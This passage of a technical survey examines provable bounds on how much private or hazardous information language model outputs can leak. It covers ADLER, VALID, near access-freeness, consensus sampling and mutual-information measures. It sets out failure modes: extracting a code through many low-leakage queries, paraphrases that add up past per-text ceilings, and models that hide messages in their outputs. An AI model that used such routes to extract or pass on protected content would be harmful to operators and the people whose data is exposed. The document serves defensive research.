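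The two models have to exchange messages while they write the answer, and these can leak. In a common arrangement, the small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one corrects them. Yuan and colleagues planted a random six-digit code in documents and asked for it. The code never appeared in an answer from this arrangement, but in 5 of 48 sessions the drafts that the cloud rejected contained all six digits. In their own protocol, ADLER, the small model sends no drafts. The cloud sends its likely continuation with probabilities, the laptop chooses every token itself, and the only thing it sends back is the beginning of the answer so far. The cloud therefore learns nothing about the document beyond what the answer reveals, even if it doesn't follow the protocol. (Timing is an exception, since how long the laptop takes may depend on the document.)

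ADLER then limits what the answer reveals relative to a public reference process, which is the same protocol with the document's influence removed. For each token, the laptop builds the reference distribution p from the cloud's reply. The cloud returns only its 64 most likely tokens, so the laptop spreads a little probability over the rest of the vocabulary. Otherwise an unlisted token would have zero probability under p, and writing it would cause an infinite privacy loss.

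The laptop next runs the small model with and without the document, and gives each token x a score s(x). In the arithmetic tests described below, the score is the logarithm of how many times likelier the document makes the token, multiplied by 1 or 2 and limited to the range from −50 to 50. The laptop draws the token from the distribution

μ(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(λ·s(x)),

in which λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the document counts. At λ = 0 this is the reference.

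Each answer has a budget β, in nats. The charge for a token is the average of ln(μ(x)/p(x)) over the tokens the laptop might draw, which is the Rényi divergence in the limit of order 1. Before each draw, the laptop picks the largest λ whose charge fits the remaining budget, then subtracts that charge. Once the budget runs out, λ stays at 0 and the rest of the answer comes from the reference. The charges therefore never add up to more than β, whichever tokens the laptop draws. Unlike PMixED, ADLER charges for the actual divergence, so an answer that hardly uses the document uses up almost none of the budget. When the budget runs out depends on the document, but the answer continues without a refusal, and the bound covers the whole answer, including any change in the text after that point.

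Suppose the cloud gives each of the ten digits the same chance at every position of a six-digit code. Writing the correct digit with certainty uses ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so the whole code would take 13.8 nats. With β = 4, the laptop can write the first digit with certainty and has 1.7 nats left, enough to get the second digit right about 89 per cent of the time. It has to guess the other four digits, so the full code comes out right about 9 times in 100,000.

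The proven limit is much looser. At β = 4, the cloud's chance of guessing the code from the answer is at most 0.34. The proof uses only the total of 4 nats, so it must allow for any process within that total, including one that gives the whole code about a third of the time and otherwise ignores the document. At β = 16 there is no guarantee for the code, because 16 is more than 13.8.

The budgets of successive answers about the same document add up, so the laptop should keep a running total for each document. If each answer has a budget of 4 nats, the cloud's chance of guessing the code is at most 34 per cent after one answer, 63 per cent after two and 89 per cent after three. From the fourth answer on, the bound gives no protection. These limits assume that the cloud initially considers all million codes equally likely. If it already knows five of the digits, the last one contains only 2.3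 nats of information, which is less than the budget for a single answer, so even the first answer has no guarantee.

Holding the chance of a correct guess to one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that under strong protection the answer can make little use of the secret. Their bound is also weaker than ordinary differential privacy because it is an average over possible answers.

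### What a useful answer costs

To find out what information answers require, Yuan and colleagues gave the system school-level word problems in which the numbers were private. The cloud model received "[N₁]" and "[N₂]" instead of the numbers, so it could work out the method but not the result. The client ran models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the cloud ran one with 7 billion.

With no budget limit, ADLER raised accuracy on 300 problems from 41 to 83 per cent for the smaller client and from 67 to 85 per cent for the larger, compared with each client working alone. Sending the cloud the full problem gave 92 per cent. The average charge was 72 nats per answer with the smaller client and 52 with the larger. The next table gives the smaller client's results with a budget, using a stricter score that accepts only answers in the prescribed format.

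| Budget per answer, in nats | Highest chance of guessing a six-digit code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one in a million | 1% |
| 4 | 34% | 1% |
| 16 | no limit | 1% |
| 32 | no limit | 6% |
| 64 | no limit | 49% |
| unlimited | no limit | 75% |

No privacy budget in the table both protects the code and allows the problems to be solved. At 16 nats, the privacy guarantee is already too weak to be meaningful, and the answers are still no better than the cloud model's guesses.

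The planted codes leaked less often than the bound allows. ADLER revealed none in 48 attempts at a budget of 4 or 16 nats, but revealed 46 of 48 with no budget. The theorem does not guarantee the result at 16 nats, where it would permit the code to appear every time.

The budget needs to be large because a ledger of this kind counts every way in which the answer depends on the document. If the cloud model would have given a number in the solution a one-in-a-thousand chance, writing that number adds about 6.9 nats, and a worked solution contains several such numbers. Numbers made up 16 per cent of the tokens, but 30 per cent of the total nats with the smaller client and 43 per cent with the larger. Other words therefore accounted for more than half the total, and some of them depended on the document only because the small model phrases things differently from the large one. The ledger has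 no way to separate nats that help someone guess the code from nats that reflect only phrasing, so all of them must be counted as dangerous.

By contrast, the secrets are small. The answer to a four-option question contains 1.39 nats and a six-digit code 13.8, while a useful solution used 52 to 72. Any limit low enough to protect the secret would therefore rule out the solution, because a limit that allows the solution would have room for about four or five codes.

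Shorter answers use less of the privacy budget. For questions that require combining facts from several private passages, with answers of at most 32 tokens, half the answers use 10 nats or less. On one set of these questions, MuSiQue, a budget of 16 nats kept nearly all of the gain over the cloud model working from the question alone. The score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 0.097 to 0.157, compared with 0.158 when the budget was unlimited. But the small model alone scored 0.150, so the cloud model contributed little, and 16 nats would still be too many to protect a code.

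A simpler approach needed no privacy budget. The cloud wrote a short program for the problem with placeholders instead of numbers, and the client ran it on the real numbers without sending anything back. This solved 69 per cent of the arithmetic problems. It works because only the numbers are private, so the cloud can supply the method for solving the problem without seeing the numbers.

### No document to withhold

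All these methods need a version of the situation without the secret. For a letter or a bank statement, the operator gets this version by leaving some text out of the prompt and running the same model again. But a hazardous fact that the model learned in training is spread over billions of parameters rather than contained in the prompt, so a second run with the same question would produce it again. The private and public distributions would then be identical, and the ledger would record no privacy loss for an answer that revealed the whole fact.

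PMixED protects training texts, but only one part of the collection at a time, so it does not solve this problem. If a fact occurs in all 80 parts, all 80 copies of the model learn it, and removing any one copy hardly changes the answer. The bound is then correct, but the answer still reveals the fact, as with the thousand documents that all contain the same code. If the original model also knows the fact, even the first copy to learn it adds no privacy loss.

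The method does apply if the model gets the hazardous fact from a document it looks up while answering. But an operator who can identify that document can also keep it out of the prompt, so a privacy budget is useful only if the document also contains something people should be allowed to learn, such as patients' treatments in a file that also gives their names.

The names in such a file are incidental to what a doctor wants to know, but someone who asks about a hazard usually wants the hazardous knowledge itself. The arithmetic problems are the closest parallel among these experiments because their answers were useless without the private numbers, and every budget small enough to protect a code removed the whole benefit. The method was public, though, so the program with placeholders could solve most of the problems without any leak. Dangerous instructions can't be divided this way because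 the method is what the operator wants to protect.

The user of ADLER is allowed to know everything in the document, and only the cloud must be prevented from learning it. With a public model, the person who reads the answer may be the one who must not learn the private information, so changing λ can only trade usefulness against leakage.

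## Bounds against a reference model that lacks the forbidden content

When a model learned a fact in training, the operator has no document to remove from the prompt, so the comparison needs a second model that never learned the fact. Suppose the fact is the code to a safe, and this reference model would state it only by luck, one time in a million. If the deployed model is never more than eight times as likely as the reference to write any given text, it states the code at most eight times in a million, no matter what anyone asks. The operator doesn't need a filter that recognises the code or a list of questions that might bring it out.

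The limit also covers groups of texts. If a thousand different sentences would reveal the code, the chance that the model writes one of them is at most eight times the reference's total probability for all of them. This makes the approach more promising for free text than checking the wording of replies, as long as the same factor applies to every sentence. ADLER's ledger for private documents also compares answers with a public reference process, but it limits an average, while the bounds here limit the probability of each text the model might write.

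### A guide that never sees the question

Some operators want a chatbot to stay on one subject, such as health advice or tax. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give such an operator a provable limit on replies about anything else. Their method, VALID, uses two models. L is a capable general model, and G, the guide, is a much smaller one trained from scratch only on text from the permitted subject. When a prompt x arrives,

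1. L writes a candidate reply y, which is N tokens long,
2. the system calculates L(y|x), the probability that L writes y in answer to x, and G(y), the probability that the guide writes y with no prompt at all,
3. the user gets y if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most k·N, where k is a threshold in bits per token, and
4. otherwise L tries again, and after T failed attempts the system declines to answer.

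Call the whole system M. For every prompt x and every reply y,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

In any one round, the system sends y only if it samples y from L and y passes the test. It samples y with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN)·G(y) for any text that passes. There are at most T rounds, so the total probability of sending y is at most T·2^(kN)·G(y).

The threshold grows with the length of the reply because small differences per token multiply. In an example from Emde and colleagues, L gives each token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to each token of a permitted text and 0.01 to each token of an outside one. L is therefore twice as likely as the guide to produce each permitted token and 10 times as likely to produce each outside token. After ten tokens the ratios are 1,024 and ten billion. A fixed threshold high enough to allow the permitted ten-token reply would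 also allow a one-token outside reply, whose ratio is 10. A threshold of 2 bits per token, a factor of 4, separates the two kinds at every length.

With that threshold and one attempt, no prompt can make the system write the ten-token outside text with probability above (4 × 0.01)^10, about one in 10^14. L alone would write it one time in 10^10.

The guide's probabilities don't depend on the prompt because the questioner writes it. If they did, a questioner's wording could raise the guide's probability for a forbidden reply, and the ceiling would rise with it. Since G(y) depends only on the reply, the ceiling is the same for every possible question. The prompt still affects what L proposes, but a prompt that makes L more likely to write an outside text also raises the ratio for that text, making it more certain to fail the test.

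In this design, the guide can't detect when a permitted sentence answers the wrong question. "Once a year" is a good reply from a tax chatbot to someone who asks how often a tax report is due, but bad advice on how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject in its reply, so that the guide would evaluate a sentence about showers.

### Shakespeare, computer news and medicine

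They tested VALID on three subjects. The guides all had the architecture of GPT-2.

| Permitted subject | Model that writes replies | Size of the guide | Outside texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 33.7 million | film reviews, a language-understanding test, an old Bible |
| Computer-science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 109.3 million | news on other subjects, and the texts in the row above |
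| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 184 million | general-knowledge questions and answers |

The Bible was chosen because its language is close to Shakespeare's. When k was set so that VALID rejected 10 per cent of permitted texts, 95 per cent of the outside texts had a ceiling below one in ten billion in all three tests.

A low ceiling alone proves little for a long text, because any particular long text is improbable. If each token has a probability of 0.1, a given 200-token reply has a probability of 10^−200 even without a safeguard. Emde and colleagues therefore compared each ceiling with the probability that L gave the same text after an ordinary prompt. In the medical test, the ceiling was at least two million times lower for 99 per cent of the outside texts, and 10^24 times lower for the median one. The median reduction was even larger for the other two subjects.

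VALID also kept most of L's usefulness at moderate settings. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, L alone answered 73.4 per cent correctly. With VALID, an answer counted as correct only if L chose the right option and the written-out correct answer also passed VALID's test. The score was 66.7 per cent when every outside text in the sample had a ceiling of one in 100,000 or less, and 47.7 per cent when the ceiling was one in ten billion. The guide alone would have done much worse, but it only has to give medical text a much higher probability than other text, so a small guide is enough.

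### One text and all its paraphrases

Each ceiling applies to one exact sequence of tokens, but someone who asks where the safe is doesn't care how the reply is worded. Suppose a message has 34 places where either of two words would do, which gives it 2^34 versions, or about 17 billion. If each version has a probability ceiling of one in ten billion, the ceilings add up to about 1.7, so they allow the system to deliver the message every time.

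In general, let H be the set of all hazardous texts of N tokens. Adding the certificate over every text in H gives

M(H|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(H),

where G(H) is the guide's total probability of writing any of them. At one bit per token and 200 tokens, the factor is 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60. To keep the hazard below one in a million with a single attempt, the guide's total would have to be below about 6 × 10^−67. No amount of sampling from the guide could confirm such a figure, and nobody can add up the probabilities of texts that nobody can list. One bit per token is also stricter than the setting that best separated medical from other texts in the experiments, which was 5.35 bits. At that setting the factor for 200 tokens is about 10^322.

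The bound can fail to protect short secrets. Suppose a reply consists only of the six-digit code, with one token per digit, and the guide has seen enough numbers to give each digit a probability of 0.1. At one bit per token, the code's probability is at most (2 × 0.1)^6, or 64 in a million. At 5.35 bits per token, the factor is about 41, and 41 × 0.1 is more than 1, so the bound does not limit the code's probability.

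Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the sum over all forbidden texts, because the set is exponentially large and hard to describe, so they certify the worst text in a finite sample. They suggest that a company that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year should aim for a ceiling of about one in a billion. That company handles about 315 million requests a year, so the ceiling is low enough if there is only one forbidden text. If there are a thousand, each with that ceiling, the guarantee allows about 300 forbidden replies a year. A text outside the sample may also have a higher ceiling than any text in it.

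The sum may greatly overstate what would happen, because L would reach it only by spreading its probability over billions of versions, each just below its own ceiling. But probability does spread this way over long replies, and the proof cannot rule it out.

The guide also offers little protection within the permitted subject. A guide trained on medical text probably assigns similar probabilities to an instruction to administer a drug and an instruction to withhold it. The tool Frias audited failed on this kind of reversal. Emde and colleagues say that VALID probably can't align a model and can only "shush" it.

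### A limit for the whole reply

VALID's rejection rule comes from work on copyright, in which the factor doesn't grow with length. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the chance that a model reproduces a protected work from its training data. For each work C they take a safe model, trained without access to C. The deployed model p is near access-free, with a cap of K bits, if for every work C, every prompt x and every set E of possible outputs

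p(E|x) ≤ 2^K · safe_C(E|x).

Because K applies to the entire reply, E can be the set of all texts substantially similar to C, whatever their wording. With K = 10, the deployed model is at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce a text in E. A model trained without a novel has practically no chance of writing a page of it, so the chance remains negligible even when multiplied by 1,024.

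The safe model gets the same prompt as the deployed one. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, both models copy it, and the definition doesn't count this as a leak. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting the poem into a word processor.

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be too expensive, so the method splits the training data into two halves and trains one model on each. If a work occurs in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. The system then gives each text the smaller of its two probabilities and scales the results up so that they add to 1. For example, suppose that one model recites poem A half the time, the other recites poem B half the time, and otherwise they write the same ordinary text with the same probabilities. Each poem has probability zero under one of the models, so the combined system writes only the ordinary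 text, and K is 1 bit.

Their second method, from which VALID derives, draws a text from a model trained on all the data and accepts it only if its probability under that model is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under each model trained on half the data. Otherwise, the system draws again until a text passes. Emde and colleagues replaced the models trained on half the data with a guide model that ignores the prompt, made the threshold grow with the text's length, and limited the number of attempts.

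Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, but Vyas and colleagues point out that copyright has looser requirements than privacy. A few leaked bits can expose a patient's diagnosis, while a few bits of a novel are unlikely to infringe its copyright. Copyright also protects only the expression of an idea, so a model may pass on the ideas in its training data. Neither allowance applies to hazardous information, because the operator wants to withhold the idea itself, and 20 bits are enough for a six-digit code. Splitting the training data, as PMixED does into 80 parts, also does nothing to withhold a fact that occurs in many documents.

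### Twenty replies of one bit each

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, uses two constructions to prove that near access-freeness doesn't prevent copying, even in the setting for which Vyas and colleagues designed it.

The method that takes the smaller of two models' probabilities doesn't fix the cap, K, in advance, because K depends on how much the models disagree about the prompt. Cohen imagines a training method that files each work under a short description of its ideas. Given the description, the model that saw the work always recites it, while the other model writes something generic but gives every possible text some tiny probability. Only the protected work then has a probability above zero under both models, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs it with probability 1. The theorem remains true, but if the second model gave the work a probability of 2^−1,000,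 K for this prompt is 1,000 bits and limits nothing. The user only had to supply the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

Fixing K for every prompt removes this failure but not the other. Cohen's reference in this case is a model that answers everything with coin flips, so its answers clearly don't depend on any secret. When his construction is applied to the six-digit code, written as 20 binary digits, the deployed model gives the correct digit for any position a user asks about. The reference gives the correct digit half the time, so the deployed model is exactly twice as likely to do so, and K is 1 bit. A user can recover the whole code with 20 questions, although each reply stays within the cap.

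A smaller K only increases the number of questions needed to extract the code. At K = 0.1, the bound still lets the model give the correct digit 53.6 per cent of the time. Asking about each position some 2,100 times, or 42,000 questions in all, and taking the majority answer for each recovers the full code with about 99 per cent probability. Cohen proves that such extraction is possible for a training dataset of any length and any K above zero, with a number of questions that grows polynomially in the dataset's length and 1/K.

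He calls the missing property composition. The ratios still combine across replies, as the caps in differential privacy do, so if twenty replies are each at most twice as likely as under the reference model, together they are at most 2^20 times as likely. An operator could therefore track the combined bound and stop at a limit, but near access-freeness only sets a cap for each prompt, not an overall limit. Differentially private training avoids the problem because its guarantee covers the trained model and therefore every reply.

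Cohen uses this to derive an alternative bound. If training is differentially private and at most one item in the data derives from each protected work, a user's chance of copying is at most about e^ε · N · β, plus a small term for δ. N is the number of protected works the data derives from, and β is the chance that the user would copy one of them using a model trained without it. With ε = 5, 200,000 works and β of one in a billion, the first term is about 3 per cent.

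The guarantee is for users Cohen calls blameless, those who would almost never copy a work if the model had not seen it. He conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion. That assumption suits a writer trying to avoid accidental infringement. A hazard budget has to hold for people who are looking for the forbidden content and use everything they know to get it, so the operator can't assume that β is small. Repetition in the data is again a problem, because a hazardous fact rarely occurs only once.

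### Several models, some of them safe

The operator may not know which of several models is clean. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes only that some number s of them are safe. The method is partly meant to address hidden messages, since a model can hide a number in an image so well that no inspection of the image can find it. Comparing the models' probabilities can still expose it, because the model that hid the number is much more likely than the others to produce that image.

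In each round, consensus sampling picks a model at random and draws a reply from it. It then computes the reply's probability under every model and accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts no reply in R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe. The third always states the code, while each safe model would state it one time in a million. When the third model proposes the code, the average of the two smallest probabilities is one in a million and the average of all three is about a third. The code passes with probability equal to the ratio of these averages, about three in a million. Over ten rounds, the system states the code at most ten times in a million.

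Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe outputs, the system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Nobody has to label or even define the unsafe outputs, and the set can contain every paraphrase of a message, because R doesn't depend on length.

Consensus sampling keeps its guarantee for long replies but can abstain often, because the safe models may rarely write the same things. If two of three models are safe and share 20 per cent of their probability, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R for R rounds, which is 35 per cent for 10 rounds and 1 per cent for 44. This overlap can be tiny for long text. Suppose two models agree at every token except that each puts 10 per cent of its probability on words the other never uses. Over 200 tokens they share 0.9^200 of their probability, less than one part in a billion, and the system almost never answers.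 If each puts only 1 per cent on such words, they share about 13 per cent. VALID allows for such differences in style by raising the ceiling with every token, so it keeps answering but with a weaker guarantee.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images, using the open model Janus-Pro-7B and 30 prompts such as "a horse running through a meadow". One of three sources hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return a doctored image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and it abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of doctored images could still be as high as 12 per cent. The two safe sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely. Independently trained text models would be a harder test, and the researchers cite experiments by Vyas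 and colleagues in which even benign language models overlapped very little.

Kalai and colleagues also bound how much information the unsafe models can leak. The system's output has the same distribution as if the safe models had written R drafts and the unsafe ones had only chosen which draft to send, or none. That choice carries at most log₂(R+1) bits, about 3.5 for R = 10 rounds. The bound covers a single prompt, and they note that leakage can accumulate over repeated calls. At 3.5 bits each, six replies could carry a six-digit code. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that records how often replies pass after failed rounds and uses this to identify models that are unsafe to draw from on a given task.

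Consensus sampling is suited to protecting a secret that only one of the models has. It is less suited to hazardous knowledge that several developers' models learned from the same public text, because all of the models are likely to state it and the system then treats it as agreement. If every model gives unsafe output for a prompt, the combined system does too. Kalai and colleagues similarly expect the method to work better against a flaw that someone planted in one model than against weaknesses that current models share.

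### A reference that is useful and ignorant

VALID, near access-freeness and consensus sampling all depend on a reference model that almost never writes the hazard but is reasonably likely to write the answers the operator wants to give. Suppose the deployed model should answer a legitimate question correctly nearly every time, and the reference would write a correct answer, in any wording, one time in a thousand. The bound must then allow the deployed model to be at least about 1,000 times as likely as the reference to write something. If the reference would write the hazard one time in a billion, the deployed model could write it up to one time in a million.

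If one factor applies to all replies, the lowest possible ceiling on the probability of the hazardous reply is therefore the reference's probability of writing that reply divided by its probability of writing the legitimate answer. A reference trained without a whole field, as in the comparison with and without beekeeping, may be about equally unlikely to write the hazardous reply and the legitimate answer. The ratio is then close to 1, and the operator must either accept a useless ceiling or keep the factor small and lose the legitimate answers. A reference that reads the prompt is more likely to write the legitimate answer, so the factor can be smaller. But the reference can then also use any information the questioner puts in the prompt.

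A chatbot with one narrow task usually has a suitable reference model. For a chatbot about Shakespeare's plays, the reference can be a model trained only on the plays. Nothing in them depends on the forbidden subjects, so the model lacks the forbidden content but still gives the permitted text a high enough probability. A suitable reference is harder to find for a locksmith's chatbot, because most of what explains how a lock works also explains how to open it without the key. A reference model trained on locksmiths' manuals therefore gives both explanations a high probability.

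For a general assistant, the operator would need a reference model trained on nearly everything except the hazardous content. Vyas and colleagues suggest training on a small, carefully checked dataset, or only on material older than the protected work. A date cutoff works for a new novel or a newly chosen code, but not for knowledge already in old textbooks. Cohen thinks experts could build a dataset of tens of thousands of items in which no two derive from the same protected work, but calls it "hopeless" to build one large enough to train a general model from scratch. Checking whether two items share a source is also easier than finding every document from which a model could infer a hazardous fact.

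A reference model can exclude dangerous dual-use knowledge when the danger lies in a specific detail found in a few identifiable documents, like a code written in the owner's notebook. But when the danger comes from combining ordinary facts, such as when the town hall opened, any useful reference model will contain those facts, and the deployed model can then output them for anyone who asks.

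## What is lost when the bound covers only expected leakage

Operators who can't find a useful worst-case cap can cap the average leakage instead, as Glukhov and colleagues do, and as Yuan and colleagues do in ADLER's ledger. An average is easier to keep low because a mechanism can occasionally leak a great deal if it leaks almost nothing the rest of the time. How much protection the operator gives up depends on what goes into the average.

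### What goes into the average

Differential privacy takes the worst case over the dataset, the record that changes and the output. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*, replace all of these with averages. They draw a dataset Z and one extra record at random from the same population, and swap the extra record for one already in Z to get Z′. A mechanism M meets their definition if

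E[D(M(Z) ‖ M(Z′))] ≤ ε,

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the privacy loss averaged over outputs, and E averages over the random datasets and records.

Suppose one employee in 10,000 earns 900,000 euros and everyone else earns 100,000, and the employer publishes the total with Laplace noise of scale 20,000. Swapping one randomly chosen employee for another usually leaves the total unchanged. About twice in 10,000 swaps, it moves the total by 800,000 euros, or 40 times the noise scale, and the average privacy loss for such a swap is 39 nats. The average over all swaps is 0.008 nats, yet the highly paid employee has almost no protection, because anyone who knows the rest of the payroll can work out that salary to within about 20,000 euros.

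The same can happen with a chatbot. If one question in 10,000 is about the safe, and the reply gives the six-digit code, the model leaks 0.0014 nats per question on average. The operator is worried about the person who asks about the safe, even though he is not a typical user.

Wang and colleagues defend expected leakage as a measure of a typical person's privacy when the worst-case ε is large only because of rare, peculiar datasets. In their two simulations, it was orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case ε. They also prove that, for a broad family of algorithms, it equals the gap between the algorithm's performance on its training data and on new data. That is a good reason to measure expected leakage, but the result doesn't concern an attacker trying to extract a secret.

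Mutual information averages over the possible secrets and the outputs. If X is the secret and Y the output, it is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X), the sum of p·log(1/p) over the possible secrets, measures the reader's uncertainty at the start, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after the output.

### Everything one time in eight

Geoffrey Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) shows how badly this average can mislead. Smith compares two programs whose secret input is a random 64-bit number. The first prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine binary digits.

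The first program reveals all 64 bits one time in eight, which contributes 8 bits to the average. The other seven times, the reader learns only that the number is not divisible by 8, which adds about 0.17 bits. The first program therefore leaks 8.17 bits on average and the second leaks 9, so the first is safer as measured by mutual information. But someone who sees the first program's output can name the number one time in eight, while someone who sees the second program's output has a 2⁻⁵⁵ chance of guessing it, or about one in 36 quadrillion.

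The first program leaves the reader with 55.8 bits of uncertainty on average, but no reader is ever left with that amount. One time in eight the reader has no uncertainty at all, and the rest of the time the reader has almost 64 bits.

Counting the guesses a reader would need doesn't help either. On average, a reader needs about 7 × 10¹⁸ guesses after the first program and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ after the second, so the first program, which is the dangerous one, again looks safer, by a factor of nearly 400. Nearly all of the first program's average comes from the seven cases in eight where the reader learned almost nothing.

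### One true reply in a hundred

A model that withholds replies at random has the same weakness. Suppose it gives the true answer to a four-option question 1 per cent of the time and otherwise stays silent. For a reader who initially gives each option a 25 per cent probability, a true reply leaks ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and silence leaks nothing, so the expected leakage is 0.014 nats.

Someone who asks 100 times in separate conversations has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting the answer. The caps on the replies add up to 1.39 nats, the whole secret, only at the hundredth question. An operator with a total budget of 0.1 nats would stop answering after seven questions, by which point the questioner has had a 6.8 per cent chance of learning the whole secret. If 1,000 people each ask once, about ten learn the answer, and they can tell the others.

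A second model could leak the same 0.014 nats by always naming an option and being right 32.4 per cent of the time, so a bound on expected leakage is the same for both models. Someone who has to pick an option immediately does better with the second model, because the silent one raises the chance of a correct pick only from 25 to 25.75 per cent. But a reader of a single reply from the second model is never more than 32.4 per cent sure of the answer, while the lucky reader of the silent model knows it for certain.

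### What an average cap does guarantee

A cap on mutual information does limit how often full disclosure can happen. No output contributes a negative amount, so other outputs cannot offset a disclosure. If a reader starts by giving each of four options a 25 per cent probability, full disclosure contributes 1.39 nats each time it happens. A cap of 0.014 nats therefore allows full disclosure at most 1 per cent of the time.

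The looser form of differential privacy, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, also permits rare total disclosure. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) gives an example of a mechanism just like the silent model, which meets this looser definition with ε = 0 and δ equal to its chance of replying. So an operator who accepts the looser definition can't object to a bound on expected leakage merely because it allows rare total disclosure.

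The looser definition has two parameters, so an operator can limit small leaks and full disclosure separately. Setting ε to 0.1 lets a model that always answers be right 27 per cent of the time, and δ can still be set to one in a billion. If a million people then ask one question each, the chance that any of them gets the full answer is about one in a thousand. A cap on average leakage limits both kinds of leak with a single number. The model that is right 27 per cent of the time leaks about 0.001 nats on average, but a cap of 0.001 nats also allows a model that gives the full answer once in about 1,400 replies. To hold full disclosure to one in a billion, the operator would have to lower the cap to 1.4 billionths of a nat, and a model that always answers could then be right only 25.002 per cent of the time.

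Some of the other losses come from assuming one particular distribution for the data, and Cuff and Yu avoid these. They require that

I(Xᵢ; Y | all other records) ≤ ε

for every record Xᵢ and every probability distribution that the data could have. The measure still averages over outputs. Like differential privacy, it limits only what a reader who knows all the other records can learn about the last one. If the records repeat one another, a reader who knows none of them can learn far more than ε, as with the code that appears in a thousand documents. Cuff and Yu prove that their condition is weaker than strict differential privacy and stronger than the form with δ. It is equivalent to the form with δ if either the records or the outputs have a finite number of possible values.

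The bound needs to hold for every distribution of the reader's prior beliefs, because mutual information depends on what the operator assumes about the reader. A model that always tells the truth leaks only 0.001 nats to a reader who was already 99.99 per cent sure of the answer, so an operator who assumes such readers could approve any model. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) gives a family of mechanisms whose mutual information falls to zero while the privacy loss grows without limit.

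"Equivalent" here means that a small enough value of one parameter guarantees any chosen value of the other, but the value needed can be very small. A cap of ε nats guarantees a δ of √(2ε), so guaranteeing a δ of one in a million requires a cap of 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats.

Cuff and Yu's caps also add up across replies. If a mechanism produces its replies independently once the data are fixed, the total expected leakage is at most the sum of the caps. If replies depend on earlier ones, the same bound holds as long as each cap holds for a reader who has seen the earlier replies. The masked code shows why this condition is necessary.

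Adding caps is less safe when they cover only average leakage over one distribution. The condition Wang and colleagues state for adding their caps is too weak. It requires only that the second mechanism meet its cap for every possible first answer. Suppose the first answer gives a national average, which one person's record hardly affects, and the second leaks 5 nats about one person, but only if the question quotes the right average. A figure chosen beforehand is right for, say, one dataset in a thousand, so the second mechanism leaks about 0.005 nats on average for any fixed question. Someone who has read the first answer can quote the right figure and get about 5 nats. The proof uses the most revealing first answer for each dataset separately, so it needs a stronger condition than the one in the lemma.

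Even Cuff and Yu's version lacks differential privacy's guarantee that the loss for two documents is at most twice the loss for one. Suppose two documents may each contain a six-digit code. If the codes match, the mechanism publishes the code 1 per cent of the time. If they differ, it reports the mismatch 1 per cent of the time. In both cases, it prints a blank the rest of the time. A reader who already knows one document can learn only whether the other matches it, so each document's expected leakage is at most 0.01 × ln 2, or 0.007 nats. But a reader who knows neither document, and expects them to match, learns 0.14 nats on average and sees the whole code one time in a hundred. Hazardous facts usually occur in many documents, so an operator needs the guarantee that is missing here.

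### Two releases that are safe one at a time

Measures that assume a particular reader also fail when that reader finds a second source. In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008), Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith tested this on k-anonymity, a popular rule for publishing tables about people. It requires the publisher to blur details such as age and postcode until every person in the table looks the same as at least k − 1 others.

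In their example, two hospitals in one city each publish such a table. Alice is 28, and her employer knows her age, her postcode and that she visited both hospitals. Four records in the first table could be hers, and their conditions are AIDS, heart disease and viral infection. Six records in the second could be hers, and their conditions are AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. Only AIDS appears in both lists, so the employer learns that she has it. Both hospitals followed the rule, and the leak would happen even if neither knew that the other existed.

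Ganta and colleagues then tried the attack on two census datasets, with occupation as the secret. From each dataset they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately.

| Census data | Possible occupations | Exact occupation revealed (k = 5) | Narrowed to four or fewer (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 30,162 people | 14 | about 12% | more than 60% |
| IPUMS, 70,187 people | 247 | about 60% | about 95% |

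The percentages are shares of the 5,000 people in both samples. Larger groups reduced the damage, and further releases increased it when the groups were small. Two stricter rules, which also control the mix of occupations within each group, did better but still allowed considerable breaches. Ganta and colleagues acknowledge that these rules were not designed for tables that overlap with other people's releases.

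k-anonymity is not an average, but it shares an assumption with expected leakage for a fixed reader, since both judge a release by what it tells someone who has seen nothing else. Strict differential privacy holds up against readers with any side information, and Ganta and colleagues prove that the form with a small δ does too. They also point out that a version based only on the total difference in probability, which is the form with ε = 0, fails completely to protect privacy. The silent model passes that test at δ = 0.01.

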